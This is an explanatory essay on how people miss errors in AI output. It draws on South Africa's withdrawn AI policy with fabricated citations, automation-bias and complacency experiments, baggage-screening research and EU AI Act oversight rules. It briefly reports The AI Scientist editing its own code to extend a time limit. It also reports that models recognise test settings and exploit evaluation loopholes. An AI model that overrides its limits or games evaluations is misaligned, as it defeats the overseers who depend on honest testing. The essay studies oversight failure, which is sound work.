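# Undetected errors in AI-generated arguments and the people who rely on them

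## How an AI system's errors can pass unnoticed

People who rely on an AI system's output may not notice when it is wrong. Psychologists were studying this problem in flight simulators in the 1990s. It has spread since, because people now use AI systems to gather evidence, analyse it and write arguments, including arguments about whether AI itself is safe. The usual safeguard is to have a person read the output before anyone acts on it.

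South Africa's cabinet approved a draft National AI Policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April with 67 references. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of them were made up. One entry credited an article to the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, a real journal whose managing editor said it had published no such article. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, which was responsible for the draft, at first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance. On 26 April its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole document. He said in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper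 verification.

Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback on the draft policy from the first version onwards. That feedback did not cover the bibliography, by his account in the headline of Whitehead (2026), *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*. He told a parliamentary committee that the department's internal checks had not flagged the references before News24 did, according to Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. The reviewers seem to have argued about the policy and accepted the reference list without checking it.

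In this case, the people relying on the AI system learned that it was unreliable sixteen days after publication, because outsiders checked. Outsiders have also found errors in other institutions' documents. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) describes a second cabinet-approved South African document, a white paper on citizenship and immigration, in which fabricated references were discovered within the same week or so. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, university researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* summarises a *Lancet* study which found that 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers now contain fabricated references, twelve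 times the 2023 rate.

All of these figures count errors that somebody eventually caught, and do not measure how many remain. A fabricated reference is also about the easiest kind of error to prove, since any reader can look for the article.

### Terms

An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs an AI system or relies on its output, and is accountable for the result. The South African department was an operator, regardless of who typed the prompt.

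*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, an official might half remember that a journal closed years ago but keep a citation to it because the software supplied it. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. An editor who checks the first thirty references and finds them all sound might accept the other thirty-seven without looking them up.

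A person makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a shadow that the screening software left unmarked. They make a *commission error* when they act on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street because the navigation app gave that route. Publishing a reference that an AI invented is a commission error. If the department had also run the list through an AI checker, received no warnings and checked no further, it would have made an omission error too.

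The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the widest recent review of the evidence, reports that older kinds of automation in aviation and monitoring work have led people both to overlook problems the system failed to flag and to follow its incorrect advice. Studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, also find this automation bias. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people who annotated material with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held a favourable view of AI. The size and duration of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions. Proposed remedies include clearer expectations of how a system performs, prompts that slow people down, and "reliance drills" with which an organisation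 monitors its staff for over-reliance. Long-term studies are scarce, and researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems in practice. The report gives no general figure for how many errors people catch.

### Error rate and detection rate

That missing figure matters because the number of hidden errors depends on it as much as on the quality of the system. Let *e* be the error rate, the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the people checking the system catch. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass the check is the undetected error rate:

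undetected error rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

In a hypothetical comparison, an older system makes many errors and has attentive checkers, while a newer one makes fewer errors but its checkers have relaxed.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 10% | 3% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 9 |
| Errors undetected | 20 (2.0%) | 21 (2.1%) |

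A more accurate system does not necessarily leave fewer hidden errors if people check its outputs less. The newer system makes less than a third as many mistakes as the older one, but it leaves its operator with one more hidden error per thousand outputs.

A more accurate AI system can let more errors pass unnoticed if people check its work less carefully, but the decline in checking has to be steep. If a system errs 10% of the time and checkers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs contain an undetected error. If the error rate then falls to 3%, undetected errors become more common only if checkers catch less than a third of errors. Once the error rate is below 2%, undetected errors are rarer than before even if nobody checks. Whether better AI makes matters worse therefore depends on whether checking declines enough to outweigh the drop in errors, which is an empirical question with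 different answers in different settings.

The question is hard to settle from inside an organisation because operators see only the errors they catch. In the example, that number drops from 80 to 9, which seems a great improvement. Operators would also see nine catches per thousand if the system had an error rate of 0.9% and the checkers missed nothing, so they cannot tell the two cases apart from the log of corrections. To learn *d*, someone has to know beforehand where the errors are, for instance by planting a few, or recheck a sample of approved work much more carefully.

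There are three reasons to expect *d* to fall as systems improve. The first is complacency, which the flight-simulator experiments tested. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that it also affects the oversight of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. A highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax and failures become harder to notice. They support this with argument and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, not with a measured detection rate. Second, checkers may lose the skill to check. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Third, the errors that remain in a good system may be harder to see, in which case *d* would fall even if people checked as carefully as ever.

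### Checking an argument

A pilot can learn of an oil-pressure problem from the gauge, a warning light or a second instrument, and if the pilot misses all of these, engine trouble will soon reveal the problem. Someone reading an argument may get no such warning when an inference fails. The event that would prove the conclusion wrong may be years away. An independent check requires someone to redo the analysis, and if they use the same AI model, they may well get the same mistake.

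Fluent prose also makes errors harder to notice. Readers have long treated clumsy writing and patchy sourcing as signs of careless thought, but a language model can write polished sentences whether or not the content is right. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that such tools "anticipate what sources and citations would make a text appear credible". The invented entries in the South African draft had authors, dates, volume numbers and page ranges. One cited a real issue of the *Journal of African Law* that contains no such article.

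References are the easiest part of an argument to check. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24, looked up three references in a draft and concluded that they did not exist. If the draft had instead cited six real papers that did not support its claims, a search would have found all six, and only someone who read them would have noticed the problem. If the sources were sound but the reasoning from them was not, a reader would need to know the subject about as well as the author should have, and to put in a similar amount of thought, to find the error.

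Passi and Singh point out that an AI agent's work can contain assumptions, shortcuts and substitutions that are invisible in the final result. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers noticed this during testing, but a reader with only the final write-up would have been much less likely to notice it.

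Arguments have one advantage over gauges, because a published document remains available for anyone to examine, whereas a needle's flicker may last only two seconds. News24's journalists could check the list entry by entry and write to the editors. This advantage depends on publication and on readers who have time and a motive to look.

### When the argument is about safety

The South African mistake was reversible because the document was a draft for comment. The minister withdrew it and now expects a new version by March 2027. The mistake caused embarrassment and a delay of about a year.

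Some decisions about AI can't be corrected afterward. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe enough, and may set out its reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If that argument is wrong and everyone accepts it, the developer may release a system that can help someone build a weapon or that acts in ways nobody can stop. A company can switch off a service it hosts, but it can't undo what the system has already done. It also can't recall a model once other people have copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

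Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Developers also use AI to help with evaluations, so the assessment of one system depends partly on the reliability of another.

Even a low undetected error rate adds up over many decisions. At the 2% rate of the older system above, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of 35 independent safety arguments is wrong and accepted (1 − 0.98³⁵ is about 0.51). A wrong argument can still have a true conclusion, and most systems with a flawed safety case would presumably do no great harm. The path from accepted error to catastrophe is inferred rather than observed. Bengio and colleagues describe the broader worry, that people whose judgement has weakened will oversee AI badly across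 whole sectors, as highly speculative. The risk still deserves attention because people usually discover an undetected error by suffering its consequences, and correcting it then is too late if the consequences are permanent.

### Rules that count on people noticing

The European Union's AI Act allows for the possibility that a person overseeing an AI system will miss its errors, whereas human-oversight rules generally assume that the person will notice them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard that output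 and stop the system. Paragraph 4(b) explicitly names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and calls for overseers to be enabled "to remain aware" of it.

Article 14 of the AI Act asks for awareness of automation bias, but a person can know that people over-trust machines and still miss an error. The article sets no detection rate and does not require anyone to measure one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, finds the awareness duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Passi and Singh make a similar point about oversight in general, that users are often responsible for catching failures without having the visibility, time or authority to do so.

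For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. If each person catches 30% of errors and they work independently, the two together miss 49%, compared with 70% for one person alone. Two people who trust the same software for the same reasons will miss more.

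These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

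## Flight-simulator experiments on watching reliable automation

The EU's rule on human oversight assumes that people who know about automation bias can stay alert to a machine's mistakes. Psychologists doubted this forty years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed process plants and aircraft cockpits where computers did the routine work and people monitored them. She argued that designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

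Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to that job. Vigilance studies since 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system isn't working, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

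In her paper, she argued from scattered evidence and did not measure how many failures people miss. A group at the Catholic University of America in Washington measured this about ten years later.

### The experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

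The participants did three tasks at the same time, in separate windows on a 14-inch screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window. They kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. They also had to watch four temperature and pressure gauges for faults, most of which the automation detected and corrected. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale. If the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the fault was corrected within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

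The experimenters told all participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said the automation was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching whatever it missed.

For the constant-reliability group, the automation detected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Over two consecutive blocks, the automation therefore missed an average of nine faults per person in both groups. Each person in the variable group had nine misses, while those in the constant group had either four or fourteen.

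Participants in the constant-reliability group caught about 33% of the automation's failures on average, and those in the variable-reliability group caught about 82%. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the first ten minutes, but a significant one in each of the eleven blocks that followed.

The researchers also checked for simpler explanations of the variable group's better detection. Both groups had been good at spotting faults in practice, when they did the gauge task by hand. The groups also responded equally quickly and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not detected faults better by neglecting its other work.

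In the last twenty minutes the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to catch all sixteen faults in each block. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

How reliable the automation was mattered less than whether its reliability stayed constant. When it did, people whose automation missed almost half of the faults did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed an eighth. The experimenters explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first use it, and stop revising that attitude if the device keeps behaving the same way. But each half of the constant group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them.

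In the second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught the failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people had missed them in the first experiment because two other tasks competed for their attention. In an earlier simulation of air-traffic monitoring, researchers also did not find the expected drop in detection when a computer helped look for conflicts between aircraft.

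People in the simulator missed faults because so much was happening elsewhere. Bainbridge emphasised a different mechanism, in which operators miss a fault because almost nothing happens on the display. The single-task result does not refute her, since faults occurred about every forty seconds. Failures are much rarer in most real jobs, and studies of baggage screening show that rarity itself lowers detection.

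The formula for undetected errors shows how much a drop in checking can matter. Here the error rate is the share of faults that the automation misses. Suppose that the people with 87.5% reliable automation caught the same third of its failures as the rest of their group:

| | Constant, high reliability | Variable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the automation missed (*e*) | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| Share of those that people caught (*d*) | 33% | 82% |
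| Faults nobody caught, *e*(1 − *d*) | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The variable automation missed more than twice as many faults, yet fewer faults got past both the machine and the person. People checked the better machine so much less that its better detection didn't make up for the difference. It doesn't follow that designers should make a machine worse to keep people alert. Bainbridge had warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its designers artificially raised its failure rate.

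The same laboratory repeated the main result in a small study of twelve people. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed failures only because the gauges were off to one side. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly.

### Pilots, crews and training

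The participants in these experiments were not pilots flying a realistic cockpit, so the results don't show that professionals would do as badly. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested airline pilots in *Automation bias* (1998). During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude, without raising a warning. The pilots missed around half of these failures. Missing one is an omission error. The experimenters also displayed a false engine-fire warning while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, which is a commission error. Afterwards, many of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

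That false memory matters for anyone who investigates such errors by asking people what they checked, because the pilots' accounts made their checking sound more thorough than it was.

Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

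Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some students a computer aid that was usually right and gave others no aid. Both groups could also see gauges that were always right. The students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while the students without it noticed 97% of the same events.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) tested whether a second person helps by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong directions. A crew may therefore provide little or none of the benefit of two independent checkers. However, crew members share a display and talk to each other, and each may assume that the other is watching. The experiment did not test separate verification by two people,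 which the AI Act requires for biometric identification matches.

In the same study, teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This makes sense if training mainly teaches people to doubt the messages they see. With an omission error there is no message to doubt, so people can avoid it only by continuing to check everything else without being prompted.

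Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. In their account, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who trusts the automation looks at it less, or looks without taking in what it shows. They found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

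Training can help somewhat even if it "cannot prevent" the problem. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training, instead of only telling them that the aid could fail. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but it is not clear that the training was enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Experiencing failures seems to work better than being warned about them, which is a reason to doubt that the AI Act's call for awareness will achieve much by itself.

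### Losing the skill to check

People who pay full attention can still miss an error if they no longer know what a correct result looks like. Bainbridge described this as a separate problem with automation. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments. After months of only watching, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, and may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their own adjustment. Operators tend to have to take over from automation when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than usual, even though their skills have declined from lack of practice.

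Knowledge fades with disuse, as manual skill does. People recall things more easily when they use them often, and Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. She was concerned that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the largest investment in training. A recent example of the same kind of loss is the clinicians who became worse at finding tumours unaided after three months with AI support.

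A person who is not controlling a process also loses track of its current state. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone who has to take over without warning can't do.

Researchers later asked whether these costs grow with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a job the machine takes over. A medical system with a low degree of automation might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms, while systems with higher degrees would combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or give the treatment themselves. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, led by Onnasch, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance and less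 workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed and poorer understanding of what the system was doing. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and performance. The average correlation was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown, with the second figure based on nine studies. The negative correlation after a breakdown was much stronger, at −0.90, in studies that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do, but only two experiments appear to have supplied that figure. Most of the 18 studies used students, and the method ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, which discards the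 size of the effects.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The experiment compared running test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system manually with running them at three degrees of computer automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not handle the failure worse, and they scored better on the experimenters' measure of how well operators understood the situation.

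Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, so this study tested something else. A valve failed, but the computer system helping the operators kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that eight crews in each ordering of the conditions might be too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend. The objection about the valve is strong, because the study set out to test a claim about aids that fail.

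Wickens and colleagues also accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in complex workplaces and that it is not yet known whether the effect applies there.

In another study in a realistic setting, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that workload fell as the level of automation rose, in disrupted as well as normal conditions, and that performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. They also thought that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit at lower cost. The lumberjack effect therefore has reasonable support from laboratory studies but little from work outside the laboratory.

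### Whether complacency is a real state

People in the simulator experiments missed failures. Calling them complacent implies that they should have watched more closely, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missed failures alone don't show this. A person with several things to watch has to divide their time, and a rational person will look less often at a source that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their time optimally will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the person looked less often.

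Glancing at the gauges every 30 seconds might have been a sensible choice in the simulator. Each fault that the automation missed was visible for ten seconds, so someone who glanced that often and always noticed a displaced pointer would catch a third of these faults, about what the constant-reliability group managed. To catch 82%, they would have to look about every 12 seconds. When the automation was 87.5% reliable, it missed only two faults in ten minutes, so most of the extra glances would find nothing. Any fault a person missed then corrected itself, and the experimenters had told people to focus on the other tasks.

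Some of the results are harder to explain this way. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block had more reason to look than people whose automation missed two, but they did not catch a significantly larger share. If the constant group had sensibly moved its attention to the joystick and the fuel, one might also expect it to have done better at them, and it did not. A defender of the rational account could reply that people should check automation more often when its quality changes, because its next block is harder to predict. The experiment can't settle this because it recorded which faults people responded to, not how often they looked.

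Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk label, a familiar word that sounds like an explanation but identifies no mechanism. An investigator sees that a pilot missed a warning, concludes that the pilot was complacent, then cites complacency as the reason. No observation could prove this explanation wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves conceded in 1992 that the term was poorly defined. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", and an investigator can nearly always call an assumption unjustified after an accident.

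When an accident is blamed on a complacent operator, the natural response is also more training or a stricter procedure. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of irony to their own field, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation can add to the problems the field is supposed to reduce.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They mainly defended the three concepts in their title, which critics had also dismissed as folk models. They argued that researchers can measure each concept separately from performance and use it to make falsifiable predictions. For instance, someone with poor situation awareness can still perform well by luck, so situation awareness isn't just another name for good performance.

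The experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey comes closer to answering Moray and Inagaki's point about complacency itself. Participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and they could check each diagnosis by opening particular readings. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of them each person opened, so they measured checking directly instead of inferring it from a missed failure. People generally opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. However, this measure still treats full verification as the standard, and a rational person might skip some of it when the aid is nearly always right.

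The critics are right that a low detection rate does not show what someone was thinking. The rate still matters to an operator who needs to know how many errors get through, but the right remedy depends on its cause. If people check too rarely given the stakes, training or practice with failures may help. If they are already dividing limited time sensibly, only more time, fewer competing tasks or an easier way to check will help them catch more errors.

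### From gauges to text

Of the conditions in these experiments, having other tasks to do at the same time applies most directly to people who read AI-written text. An official who reviews a draft between meetings is in a similar position to someone watching gauges while flying with a joystick. The single-task experiment suggests that the official would catch more errors if checking were their only job for a while.

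The simulator results provide little evidence about how many errors a careful reader would find in an argument. Anyone can see that a pointer has left the middle of its scale, so the participants needed little more than attention. Finding a bad inference also takes knowledge of the subject.

If a computer makes a decision because human judgement is not good enough, Bainbridge asked, how can a human judge whether the decision is right? The person can only ask whether it seems acceptable, and she concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Her example was a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow, and a long AI-written analysis can put its reader in the same position. She thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient.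 For written analysis, this would mean shorter steps and sources that the reader can open, and probably giving up some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

A reader of text has no ten-second limit, so Moray and Inagaki's question becomes how many claims to check, given how long each check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes and redoing an analysis may take days, so even a sensible reader will leave most of a long document unchecked. A reader of a safety case should check much more than a reader of a routine memo, because a mistake could do much more harm. Researchers could borrow the method of Bahner and colleagues and record which sources a reviewer opens. This would be more reliable than asking reviewers what they checked, given what the pilots remembered about their engine fire.

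Variable reliability may not keep readers of AI-generated arguments alert as it did people in the simulator, even though AI systems are better at some subjects than others. People in the simulator could see a pointer drift while the green light stayed on, and so could learn that the automation was less reliable during a given ten-minute period, whereas fluent prose gives no such sign. A reader who never discovers the errors will experience the system's reliability as constant, and people in the simulator caught a third of the failures when reliability was constant.

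The lumberjack studies are also an imperfect match, because most of their evidence on failure concerns people who take over after an obvious breakdown, whereas a language model that makes a mistake usually keeps writing. The distinction between analysing information and choosing an action may still be useful, because readers who ask an AI for the relevant documents have to form their own view, a step they can skip if they ask for a recommendation. Experiments with chatbots would need to test whether forming their own view makes people better at catching a wrong answer.

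## Baggage screening and the use of planted errors

In the flight simulator, a gauge went wrong about every forty seconds, but a baggage screener can work for weeks without seeing a real weapon. Similarly, someone who reviews the output of a good AI system mostly reads correct statements. Psychologists call the share of cases that contain a target *prevalence*. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the targets.

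In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in displays that imitated X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent photographs overlapping on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each display for as long as they liked, whereas the simulator's faults disappeared after ten seconds.

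Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no" give up each search a little sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found a tool. Later studies also found that people want stronger evidence before they answer "yes". This habit is sensible in most of life, because an ambiguous shape is usually harmless when dangerous ones are rare. It keeps total mistakes low, but people miss a larger share of the rare targets.

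In these experiments, people missed fewer tools overall at the lower prevalence, even though they detected a smaller share of them. Among 1,000 displays, they would miss 35 of 500 tools at the higher prevalence (a 93% detection rate) and 3 of 10 at the lower one (70%).

The drop in detection may be steeper for very rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At those rates, players searching 10,000 bags would miss an item 8 times if it appeared in 100 of them, and about 11 times if it appeared in 15. These figures are rough because each detection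 rate is an average over items of different frequencies. Players also seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, so a reviewer who finds bad references in AI-written reports every week might still overlook a kind of error that turns up once a year.

### Hasty key presses

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people in such experiments often saw the tool but had already pressed the key for "no". They repeated the experiment with twenty volunteers and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

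| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed without the correction key | Tools missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people with the key had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about the same share as the group without it. Those without the key tended to slow down just after missing a rare tool, though nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed these tools but answered too fast.

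Later experiments, summarised in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), confirmed this explanation only for easy searches. The chance to correct an answer can remove the effect when the display is simple and contains few objects. In harder searches, including those of realistic luggage X-rays, people still missed more of the rare targets even when they could change their answers or had to confirm them.

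Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explained radiologists' mistakes, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the volunteers in their experiment took less than three seconds per display. They also cited a laboratory study in which the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it.

For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, under invented names. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. With the planted cases included, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session,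 where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that the clinic had missed.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence. But the radiologists believed that the clinic cases were real patients, which should have made them more careful there. The result is fairly good evidence that experts who take their time also miss things more often when those things are rare.

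People who approve short AI outputs from a queue may well make hasty errors, which an undo button would help them correct. Someone who spends an hour on a long AI-written analysis is more like the radiologists.

### Threat image projection

Evans and her co-authors planted cancers for a single study, but many countries require airports to plant fictional weapons all the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called threat image projection. Software sometimes adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

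The airport knows which images contain a fictional weapon, so it can measure each screener's detection rate. That rate applies only to the kinds of threat in the image library, so a screener with a good score might still miss a weapon that looks unlike any of them.

There is less evidence that the system improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite field research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that had not. Screeners in that research also said the system made their work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, such as training. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether the system works or which settings work best.

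Laboratory experiments provide some support for planting. In an earlier series of seven experiments, Wolfe and his colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms. The lack of improvement from pairs is consistent with the results for flight-simulator crews, who missed as much as people working alone.

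Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets throughout the task, as airports do. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays made the students better at finding the ordinary Ts, without causing more false alarms.

In the next experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. When four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% in one experiment. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the experimenters planted most often, which may explain the difference. Planting targets worked even when nobody told the students about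 their mistakes, although feedback improved their results.

The participants were students looking for simple letters, so the effect may be weaker or broader with real bags. Planting guns and knives might teach people to look for weapons in general, but nobody has shown this. For AI-written text, the result suggests that if an organisation plants only invented references, its reviewers will become good at finding those but not necessarily other errors.

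Planting also takes up time that reviewers could spend on real cases. Chen and Howe compared planting with the practice of an Australian breast-screening service, where two radiologists read every mammogram. In the planting condition, one person examined each real image and used the time saved to examine planted ones, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers, who were not radiologists, looked for letters in one experiment and artificial tumours in another. With planting, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

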